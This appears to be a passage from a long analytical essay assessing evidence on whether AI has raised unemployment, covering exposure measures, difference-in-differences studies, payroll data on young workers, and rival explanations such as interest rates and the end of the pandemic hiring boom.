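For the argument about unemployment, the measure's most serious limitation is that it does not separate AI use that helps workers from AI use that replaces them. A programmer who hands a piece of code to Claude and checks the result has automated a task but still has a job, and may be more productive in it. A company that answers customers' questions through the API has also automated a task, and may need fewer representatives. The measure gives both uses full weight, so high observed exposure shows that AI is changing a job, but not whether employment in it will rise or fall. Yin and Ogut argue that usage data capture help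 for active users better than the replacement of workers, because people who have lost their jobs to AI no longer appear in the records as users doing that work.

### Other measures and the ranking of jobs

Researchers at Microsoft built a similar measure, an "applicability score" for each occupation, from about 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant in September 2024. Yin and Ogut find that Copilot's users resemble the American workforce more closely than Claude's do. An older measure, which Felten and colleagues published in 2021, is based on crowdsourced ratings of the abilities that jobs require rather than on conversations. It covers 774 occupations, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven measures of exposure. The 2021 measure predates ChatGPT, so it was not designed around language models.

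Across 756 occupations, Mouchel and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.70 between observed exposure and the Eloundou scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of that agreement is automatic, because Anthropic uses the Eloundou scores as a filter. But measures built separately also tend to place office jobs near the top and manual jobs near the bottom.

Measures of AI exposure generally agree that desk work is more exposed than physical work, but they agree much less about which office jobs are most exposed. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) introduces a measure based on what AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its correlation with the Eloundou scores is about 0.92 overall, but only about 0.4 when physical tasks are left out, so most of the agreement comes from separating desk work from physical work. Brookings also notes that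 several clerical occupations rank high on theoretical exposure but low on actual use.

None of the Claude or Copilot measures that Yin and Ogut tested had a correlation above 0.41 with the rates of AI use that workers in each occupation reported in surveys. The survey rates reflect whether people use AI at all, while the platform measures depend on which tasks they use it for, so the two need not match closely. But a correlation of 0.41 is too low to treat Anthropic's ranking as a record of AI adoption across the economy.

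Comparing the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent with zero measured exposure largely means comparing office work with manual and in-person work, so the choice of measure should make relatively little difference. It matters a great deal for claims about particular white-collar jobs, such as whether accountants are more exposed than paralegals.

### Updates since March 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published new exposure scores for occupations since March. Its June report compared the existing scores with users' estimates of what AI can do, and Mouchel and colleagues were still using the March scores in November. The measure is therefore based on usage from August and November 2025, which predates the AI models that people use in late 2026.

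In September, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) added a separate index for physical work. According to the paper, robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for 0.3 percent of job tasks. In theory, robots and language models together could handle about 80 percent of job tasks, weighted by working time, but this figure does not change the observed exposure of cooks or mechanics.

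Anthropic (2026) reported that people used the Claude app for a wider range of tasks in February 2026 than in the previous November, which should push more tasks over the threshold and raise exposure. But the share of collaborative use also rose slightly, which would lower exposure.

An update could also change which jobs belong in the most exposed group. Yin and Ogut compared Claude's usage data from December 2024 and February 2026 and found that 41.8 percent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking, though the overall order stayed similar. They ranked occupations by conversations rather than by observed exposure, and the threshold in the observed exposure formula might reduce this movement. Still, an occupation near the bottom of the top quarter in the 2025 data could easily fall outside it in 2026.

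## Comparing unemployment in exposed and unexposed jobs

McCrory's main evidence that AI has not raised unemployment is a comparison from the March 2026 paper that introduced the exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory examined whether unemployment had risen more among people in highly exposed jobs than among people in jobs with no measured exposure. The national unemployment rate doesn't isolate AI's effect, because much else has affected it since 2022.

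### How difference-in-differences works

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in one group with the change over the same period in another. Take these invented numbers:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in exposed jobs | 2.5% | 3.7% | +1.2 points |
| Unemployment in unexposed jobs | 5.0% | 5.8% | +0.8 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 points |

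The method uses the 0.8-point rise in unemployment in unexposed jobs to estimate how much unemployment in exposed jobs would have risen without AI. Unemployment in exposed jobs rose 1.2 points, so the method attributes the other 0.4 points to AI. Without the comparison, the whole 1.2-point rise would be blamed on AI. The comparison also has to include the period before AI arrived, because unemployment was already lower in exposed jobs then and still is, so the later figures alone would make AI look harmless.

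That is correct only if unemployment in exposed jobs would have risen by the same 0.8 points without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether the two groups' unemployment rates rose and fell together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something other than AI could still have made the rates diverge later.

### The March result and the July update

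Massenkoff and McCrory gave each person in the CPS the exposure score of their occupation, or of their last occupation if they were unemployed. They compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest scores and the 30 percent who scored zero, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chart that Anthropic published with the paper starts in 2016, so it also shows both groups before and during the pandemic.

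The researchers chose unemployment over job postings or employment because it captures harm most directly. An unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, while a drop in postings for one role might only mean that employers are advertising more of a related role.

Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed workers has risen slightly relative to unexposed workers, but chance differences in who answers the survey could alone produce a change of that size.

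Massenkoff and McCrory tried cutoffs for "most exposed" ranging from the top half of workers to the top 5 percent. With each cutoff, unemployment in the exposed group stayed flat or fell relative to other workers. They also found no clear effect among workers aged 22 to 25, or when they used government records of unemployment insurance claims instead of survey answers.

According to Lichtenberg, McCrory reported in July that the situation of exposed workers had not worsened relative to that of unexposed workers in newer data. Taken literally, this is a little stronger than the March result, which was a slight rise with a wide margin of error. Lichtenberg gives no estimate or margin of error for the update, so the March paper is still the better source on how small an effect the comparison can detect.

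### How large an effect could go unseen

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Massenkoff and McCrory give a ballpark estimate that their comparison has enough power to detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point.

The most exposed quarter of the 172 million people in the labor force is 43 million people, so 1 percentage point of unemployment in that group is about 430,000 people. AI could have put several hundred thousand people out of work without producing a statistically significant result. The table shows what different effects would mean if they fell entirely on that group.

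| Rise in the exposed group's unemployment rate | Additional unemployed | Rise in the national rate | Would the comparison detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | About 130,000 | Under 0.1 points | Probably not |
| 1 point | 430,000 | 0.25 points | Borderline |
| 3 points | 1.3 million | 0.75 points | Yes |
| 40 points | 17 million | About 10 points | Yes |

The 1-point limit may be somewhat optimistic. Massenkoff and McCrory derive it from the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with their data. If 1 point is the distance from the middle of a 95 percent interval to its edge, a true 1-point effect would produce a significant result only about half the time. A common standard is to detect an effect four times out of five, which would take a rise of about 1.4 points, or roughly 600,000 people.

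The estimate is also an average over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Suppose AI had no effect for 30 months and then raised unemployment in exposed jobs by 2 points for the next 10. The average over all 40 months would be only 0.5 points, too small to detect. A late effect is quite plausible, given how limited the models of 2022 and 2023 were. The chart could show a recent jump, but each month's figure is based on far fewer survey answers than the average is.

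Large effects would be easier to detect. In one of Massenkoff and McCrory's examples, employers lay off the most exposed tenth of all workers, which is 40 percent of the most exposed quarter (10 ÷ 25). Unemployment in that quarter rises from 3 to 43 percent. In their example, the national rate rises by 9 points, from 4 to 13 percent. Adding a full tenth of the labor force to the unemployed would give about 14 percent, so their figure implies that the exposed group makes up slightly less than a quarter of the labor force (40 points × 22.5 percent = 9 points).

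An unemployment rate of 13 percent is within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent and would be obvious without a statistical comparison. The other example, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", is a better test of the method. US unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and a similar doubling in the most exposed jobs would take their rate from 3 to 6 percent. The national rate would rise by only about 0.75 points, which people could easily attribute to an ordinary slowdown, but the comparison should reveal the increase in exposed jobs. The comparison shows no such increase, which is strong evidence that no white-collar recession of that size had happened by early 2026, but weak evidence against an effect of half a point, or about 215,000 people.

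### What the comparison assumes

The comparison assumes that, without AI, unemployment in the two groups would have changed by the same number of points. That was not true during the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among the less exposed workers, who were more likely to have in-person jobs. The two groups have followed largely similar trends since then, but the pandemic makes it hard to choose the "before" period.

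Including 2020 in the baseline would exaggerate any harm from AI, because unemployment among cooks and bartenders was so high that year that its later fall would make office workers seem worse off by comparison. Using only 2022 could hide harm. Restaurants and hotels were short of staff that year, so unemployment in unexposed jobs may have been unusually low, and its return to normal could mask damage in exposed jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, address this problem by comparing 2026 with the previous four years rather than one.

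Interest rates affect the groups differently too. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet showing that highly exposed occupations cluster in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates. Job postings for these occupations began to fall around the time of the first increases, months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

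Employers also gave AI a small role in their accounts from early 2026. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) quotes the January Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports from businesses, in which officials described AI's current impact on employment as "limited". One staffing firm said AI was not a factor in its larger clients' layoffs, though an IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

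Higher interest rates should therefore have made exposed workers look worse off after 2022 even if AI had no effect. Massenkoff and McCrory found almost no relative rise in exposed workers' unemployment, which gives some support to McCrory's position. But when the economy slows, unemployment usually rises by more percentage points among less educated workers, who are more common in the unexposed group, and that could offset a loss caused by AI in this comparison. Brookings notes that exposed and unexposed jobs also differ in how much tariffs and pandemic over-hiring affected them, and in their suitability for remote work and reliance on immigrant workers. There is no good reason to expect all these differences to cancel out.

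The comparison also assumes that AI does not hurt both groups equally. If AI raised unemployment by 1 point in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, the comparison would show zero, and Massenkoff and McCrory accept that they would not attribute such a rise to AI. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) describes how harm could spread. A firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the skilled worker uses the free time to take on work from the others, and the firm dismisses one of the less skilled workers. AI has eliminated a job, but the person who lost it was not in an exposed occupation. Office workers who lose their jobs could also take restaurant or warehouse jobs that other people would have had.

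Past shocks did affect both groups. Office workers also lost jobs in the spring of 2020, and comparing them with in-person workers would have shown only the difference between the two groups' losses. Higher interest rates reduce spending throughout the economy, including in restaurants. But the national unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in November 2026, limits how much AI can have harmed both groups. If AI had added 2 points in every kind of job, unemployment would have been 2 percent without it, lower than in any month since the monthly figures began in 1948. A shared increase of a few tenths of a point is much more plausible.

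Massenkoff and McCrory also assume that AI will hurt the jobs with the highest average exposure first, though they acknowledge research that suggests otherwise. In an O-ring model, one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so employment might fall only once AI has reached every task in a job. A job in which AI does a little of every task could then be at greater risk than one in which it does most tasks and none of the rest. Moving the cutoff helps if the damage is confined to the most exposed jobs, but not if average exposure is the wrong way to rank jobs.

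A large unemployment gap opened between exposed and unexposed jobs during the pandemic, so the comparison can detect a shock that hits one group first. Such a gap wouldn't be enough to blame AI, though, because exposed jobs also weakened first during the interest-rate cycle in 2022, when language models could do very little of the work.

### Other comparisons of unemployment

Eckhardt and Goldschlag published their study in August 2025 through the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. They also used the CPS but divided workers into fifths using Felten and colleagues' 2021 exposure measure. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. They found no increase in exposed workers leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations.

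Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other exposure measures. Two of these, both based on a language model's ratings of tasks, showed a small relative rise in unemployment for the most exposed workers between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points with the Eloundou scores and about 0.3 points with a measure by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. Eckhardt and Goldschlag call the differences "really quite small", which is fair, but in a fifth of the labor force they equal between 70,000 and 100,000 people. Effects of that size would be well below Massenkoff and McCrory's detection limit. Eckhardt and Goldschlag do not claim that AI caused the differences.

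In *What is really happening to jobs?*, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reran Eckhardt and Goldschlag's code on data running into 2026. They found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. They interpret this as a broadly weakening labor market rather than job losses from AI.

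| Data through | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (Eckhardt and Goldschlag) | +0.30 points | +0.94 points | −0.64 points |
| 2026 (SIEPR) | +0.77 points | +0.85 points | −0.08 points |

Both studies found that unemployment rose no faster among exposed workers over the whole period, but the trend turned against them in the last year. Between early 2025 and 2026, the increase since 2022 grew by almost half a percentage point for the most exposed fifth of workers and shrank slightly for the least exposed fifth, a relative shift of about 0.56 points in roughly a year. Some of this shift may not be real, because quarterly figures for a fifth of the labor force are noisy and the two studies may measure from slightly different points in 2022. Still, we would expect a shift like this if AI had begun to affect exposed workers in 2025.

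Equal rises in points can also mislead when the groups start from different levels. Suppose unemployment in 2022 was 3 percent in the most exposed fifth and 6 percent in the least exposed. A rise of 0.85 points is then about a seventh of the least exposed group's original rate. If a slowdown normally raised every group's rate by the same proportion, the most exposed fifth's rate should have risen by only about 0.4 points, and the slowdown would leave roughly half of the actual increase unexplained. The answer therefore depends on whether the rises are compared in points or proportions, and economists have no general rule for choosing between them here.

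Unemployment insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on a household survey. The California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, built a monthly tracker of them with the state's employment department. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise after ChatGPT's release among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and more sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. They were also elevated in technology sectors, where pandemic over-hiring and higher interest rates are obvious alternative explanations.

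In the tracker's September update, claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly from the month before, but within the range of recent fluctuations. The three-month average fell from about 71,800 to 65,300 in jobs with high observed exposure, and from about 52,200 to 49,900 in jobs with high potential exposure.

Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school, the group that many people expect AI to hurt first. Their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. Using difference-in-differences, they found no significant rise in unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points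 to the rate, but this broader measure hadn't risen significantly either. This design mostly avoids comparing people in very different jobs, such as professionals and dishwashers, but AI could have hurt the older graduates too.

In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

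### Evidence that exposed workers have lost ground

Some economists had reported a link between AI exposure and unemployment well before McCrory's essay. Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan of the St. Louis Fed found a correlation of 0.57 between AI exposure and the rise in unemployment from 2022 to 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, not by how much, so a strong one is compatible with a small effect on unemployment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, November 2026) described what appeared to be an internal Goldman Sachs report showing higher unemployment in more exposed industries outside technology, including finance and telecommunications. The report compared industries rather than occupations, which makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from that of a downturn in a particular industry.

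The most direct challenge to McCrory came from the Cleveland Fed on 9 November. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster than before.

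Economists at the Richmond Fed had reached a similar result in August. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) divides workers into four groups using an exposure measure based on the overlap between AI patents and job tasks. For decades, unemployed people in the four groups left unemployment at rates that rose and fell together. Since 2023 the rates have diverged, falling most in the most exposed occupations.

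Slower job finding can do a lot of harm without raising unemployment very much. If the flows into and out of unemployment are steady,

unemployment rate = job-loss rate ÷ (job-loss rate + job-finding rate).

Suppose 1 percent of exposed workers lose their jobs each month and 32 percent of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate is then 1 ÷ (1 + 32), or about 3.0 percent. If only 27 percent find a job each month, the rate rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 27), or about 3.6 percent. The average search lengthens from about three months to nearly four, but the unemployment rate rises by little more than half a percentage point. Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison would probably not detect an increase that small.

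The studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Massenkoff and McCrory found a slight relative rise in unemployment that they could not distinguish from zero, and Kaymak found a relative rise. Both could be right if the true effect is a few tenths of a percentage point. The different exposure measures and Kaymak's later date may explain some of the remaining difference. Slower job finding is also consistent with the flat statewide unemployment claims in California, because people file a new claim when they lose a job, not when their search takes longer. McCrory's statement that exposed workers show no relative deterioration is harder to defend in December 2026 than it was in July.

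Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, go further and attribute the slower job finding to AI, partly because the pattern across workers differs from past recessions. They separate workers who are almost always employed, about 55 percent of the population, from a smaller group who are also strongly attached to work but become unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 points for the steadily employed and by 2 points for the others. In the Great Recession, the declines were 19 and 10 points. Among the steadily employed, the recent decline was larger in exposed occupations.

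The researchers found one earlier unemployment gap between exposed and less exposed workers, in the early 2000s, and link it to the spread of personal computers. That link is uncertain because the dot-com crash was putting programmers out of work in the same years, and a slump in technology hiring may be enough to open such a gap. Technology companies cut back again after 2022, when interest rates rose and pandemic demand faded.

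Even on Borovičková and Macaluso's reading, AI explains only a minority of the fall in the rate of leaving unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. They calculated how much each group of workers contributed to the fall, weighting each by its share of the unemployed. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the fall, and steadily employed workers from exposed occupations accounted for at most about a third. Part of that third must reflect the general slowdown that made it harder for everyone to find work.

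## Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs

McCrory's one exception to his finding is that employers appear to be hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Such a slowdown can become quite large without raising measured unemployment in those jobs, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, and first-time job seekers have none. A computer science graduate who has never worked therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and one whose last job was waiting tables in college counts as an unemployed waitress.

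Suppose employers normally hire 100,000 graduates a year into exposed jobs and cut that number to 80,000. Of the 20,000 who miss out, perhaps 8,000 take jobs in shops and restaurants, 5,000 continue studying, 2,000 give up looking and 5,000 keep searching. Only the last 5,000 count as unemployed. They add 0.003 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. If none of them has worked before, they add nothing to the rate in exposed jobs.

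### Anthropic's evidence on job starts

Massenkoff and McCrory measured hiring directly with the CPS, which interviews the same people in consecutive months. They counted how many people aged 22 to 25 reported a job they did not have the month before, and whether that job was in a highly exposed occupation or one with zero exposure. About 2 percent started an unexposed job each month, and that rate stayed stable. The rate for highly exposed jobs fell behind in 2024, dropping by about half a percentage point.

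Since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level. That average includes 2023, before the two rates had visibly diverged, so the recent fall is probably larger. Workers over 25 showed no such fall.

The result is only just statistically significant. If the threshold was the usual 5 percent, the data are compatible with anything from almost no decline to one of about 28 percent. Surveys also record job changes poorly, since a small mistake in one month's answer can look like a new job. The young people who did not enter exposed jobs may have stayed where they were, found other work or gone back to school. Anthropic corrected the chart on 8 March because the labels for the two groups were reversed, according to TechInformed.

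A far larger dataset shows a similar result, which strengthens this finding. Alone, it would be weak evidence, because it is borderline and the paper tested several outcomes.

### The "Canaries" study

ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans, has given economists at Stanford anonymized pay records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published their analysis of the records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. The latest version (2026) follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths mainly by the Eloundou scores, which measure theoretical rather than observed exposure.

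Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two changes:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 percent.

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as their employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

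Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. That growth offset most of the decline in the more exposed occupations, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent. Because this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, that is a loss of less than 0.2 percent of all jobs, while total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread displacement, so they agree with McCrory about the labor market as a whole.

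The gap comes from hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and their departure rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

Massenkoff and McCrory summarized the earlier versions of the study as showing a fall of 6 to 16 percent. The higher figure comes from the November 2025 version, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) controlled for shocks to individual firms. In effect, they compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month. If a bank stops hiring everybody because business is bad, that doesn't add to the estimated effect of AI, but it does if the bank stops hiring junior analysts while still hiring security guards.

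The shortfall grew by 4 percentage points in eleven months, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent, with both figures measured the new way, without the control for firm shocks. The earlier headline figures of 13 and 16 percent include that control, so the 6-point difference between 13 and 19 percent overstates the growth.

The new headline figure is easier to understand and check than the old one, but it does less to rule out other explanations. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the estimates with firm controls still pointed to a decline but became less stable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

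### Did the decline begin too early?

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the study mistook the effect of higher interest rates for the effect of AI. (Google sells AI models, so it has an interest in the answer.) Their argument in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) rests mainly on how early postings for exposed jobs began to fall. Among more than 238 million online postings from September 2019 to August 2025, those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022.

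They also doubt that companies could have reacted so fast. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting businesses build ChatGPT's technology into their software that March, and it did not release a version with security assurances for companies until August. Models at the time also produced false information too often for a cautious employer to plan its staffing around them.

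This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the decline in 2022 and early 2023. It says much less about what happened later.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that other factors probably explain at least part of the early decline. When they control for firm shocks, young workers in exposed jobs start to lose noticeable ground only in 2024. The later date makes AI a more believable cause, because by then the models were better and more firms used them, as SIEPR notes. It also fits the CPS data on job starts, which diverge in the same year. But the 19 percent shortfall is measured from November 2022, so AI probably didn't cause all of it.

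Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates, and in both halves young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average.

They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to interest rates is limited, because it is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, and it covers workers of all ages together. The 2022 rate increases may have hurt young office workers in a way that the measure misses. By Iscenko and Curto Millet's count, 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in the rate-sensitive information, finance and professional services industries, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

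### Why a general hiring freeze hits the young

Iscenko and Curto Millet's second argument is that a halt in all hiring can look like a turn against young workers to someone who looks only at employment by age. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stopped hiring for a year but dismissed nobody, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. The 25-year-olds would turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds would replace them. Older groups would keep their size because younger colleagues would age into them.

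McCrory's "low-hire, low-fire" explanation works in the same way. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo was still making the same argument in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson replied to the critics that "whatever it is, it's not going away".

A general hiring freeze explains why young workers suffer more than older ones, but not why young workers in exposed jobs do worse than those in other jobs, unless hiring fell further in exposed jobs for some reason unrelated to AI. One possible reason is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while many people start other jobs at 18. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at occupations with few college graduates and at workers aged 18 to 21. They found a similar divergence in both, although the data on the younger group are noisier.

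The same arithmetic weakens one of their arguments. They point out that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked, which they would not expect from a passing shock. But if everyone enters an exposed occupation at 22, and employers permanently cut hiring by 20 percent in late 2022, the 22-to-25 age group would be 5 percent smaller after one year, 10 percent smaller after two, and about 18 percent smaller by June 2026. The gap would grow every month and end up close to the measured one, even though hiring had not changed again after 2022.

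Real workers come and go at all ages, so the gap would level off sooner than in this example. For the gap to keep widening, hiring would also have to stay low throughout, even after rates came down, but it should have recovered from a purely temporary shock. Still, steady widening is poor evidence that AI's effect is growing. The number of new hires each month would be better evidence, because it reacts at once.

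### The pandemic boom, education and remote work

The end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology could also explain the decline. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results whether they leave out technology firms or all computer occupations. They also have a longer series, from firms they can follow back to 2018. In mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points above its usual position relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the other 17 took it well below its position before the pandemic. Employers could have overcorrected, but an overcorrection lasting more than three years would be unusual.

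The researchers used the same series to test several rival explanations. They estimated how far young people's employment fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, then controlled for other differences between the occupations.

| Control | Relative fall, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
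| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three together | 8.0 points |

Of the three controls, education changes the estimate the most by far. With education as the only control, the estimate is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and with all three it is not significant. About half of the original gap therefore reflects something that affects jobs for graduates in general.

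Which estimate is better depends on why recent graduates are doing worse in the job market. The pandemic may have left them less well prepared, or the supply of graduates may have outgrown demand. In either case, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better. But AI is good at the kind of textbook knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why employers want fewer graduates, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right.

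The role of remote work is harder to settle. Junior employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so a company that went remote has less reason to hire them. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as the ADP data allowed and still found a link. The two teams define "junior" differently, and Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job postings instead of payroll records. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

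The best evidence that AI matters comes from comparing how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's usage data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. An occupation one standard deviation higher in automated use (a clear but not extreme difference) had about 10 percent lower growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds. The figure was about 4 percent for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Collaborative use was not related to young people's employment in this way. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But the tasks people hand over to Claude are often standardized, and companies can also move such tasks abroad or give them to ordinary software, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

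### Do the ADP results hold for the whole country?

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms and have more workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

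This large discrepancy is a reason for caution about applying the 19 percent to the whole country. Part of it may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the survey's weights. Most of it arises in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. So the decline looks real in these white-collar industries, which people worry about most. Elsewhere, young people who did not get jobs at ADP's clients may have found similar ones at firms outside the sample, including new and small businesses. Government payroll records that Lee Tucker analyzed for the Census Bureau show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

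### Recent graduates and junior staff

Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. That is about twice the increase SIEPR found since 2022 among all workers in the most exposed occupations. An effect of AI on entry-level work could explain the rise, but so could a hiring slump that makes it harder for anyone new to the job market to find work.

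Fairlie and Wu found that graduate unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in entry-level work. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because they compared that summer with the previous four years, when hiring may already have been weakening. They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was linked to AI exposure or remote work, and found some evidence of a link with remote work.

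*The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, finds the clearest deterioration among the youngest people with advanced degrees. Their unemployment has jumped since early 2022, and no other combination of age and education shows a comparable jump. The paper suggests causes unrelated to AI, such as federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants, which would hit new PhDs especially hard.

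Anthropic's own hiring is a useful case because the company is growing fast, so a lack of money or demand cannot explain a shift away from junior staff. In October 2026 it reported that the junior share of its technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent since early 2025, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes. Postings for junior roles had fallen especially sharply since December 2025. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen, however, because a company that tripled its technical hiring would take on as many juniors at 9 percent as it had at 27 percent. Anthropic can also attract experienced people more easily than it could two years ago, which may explain part of the shift. Few employers use AI as heavily, so Anthropic's hiring may show where other firms are heading but is weak evidence of what they are doing now.

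### Separating AI from the business cycle

A recovery in hiring would be the clearest test of whether AI caused the slump. Junior jobs in exposed occupations should recover along with the rest if the cause was high interest rates or a general reluctance to hire, but lag behind if it was AI. The United States has not had such a recovery since 2022, so both explanations have mostly led to the same prediction.

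A downturn should reduce both junior and senior openings within an occupation, whereas AI that replaces beginners should reduce junior openings more. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel from the spring of 2022 and that junior postings stabilized sooner. This is probably their best evidence that AI didn't cause the decline. However, their data end in August 2025, and they infer seniority from job titles and descriptions, which may not show that an employer now expects three years' experience for what used to be a first job.

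They also argue that exposed jobs are more vulnerable in downturns, because postings for them fell more in early 2020, when language models could not have been the cause. But in the ADP data, hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in other jobs during the pandemic. Postings and hires can evidently move in different directions, so a convincing study would need data on both.

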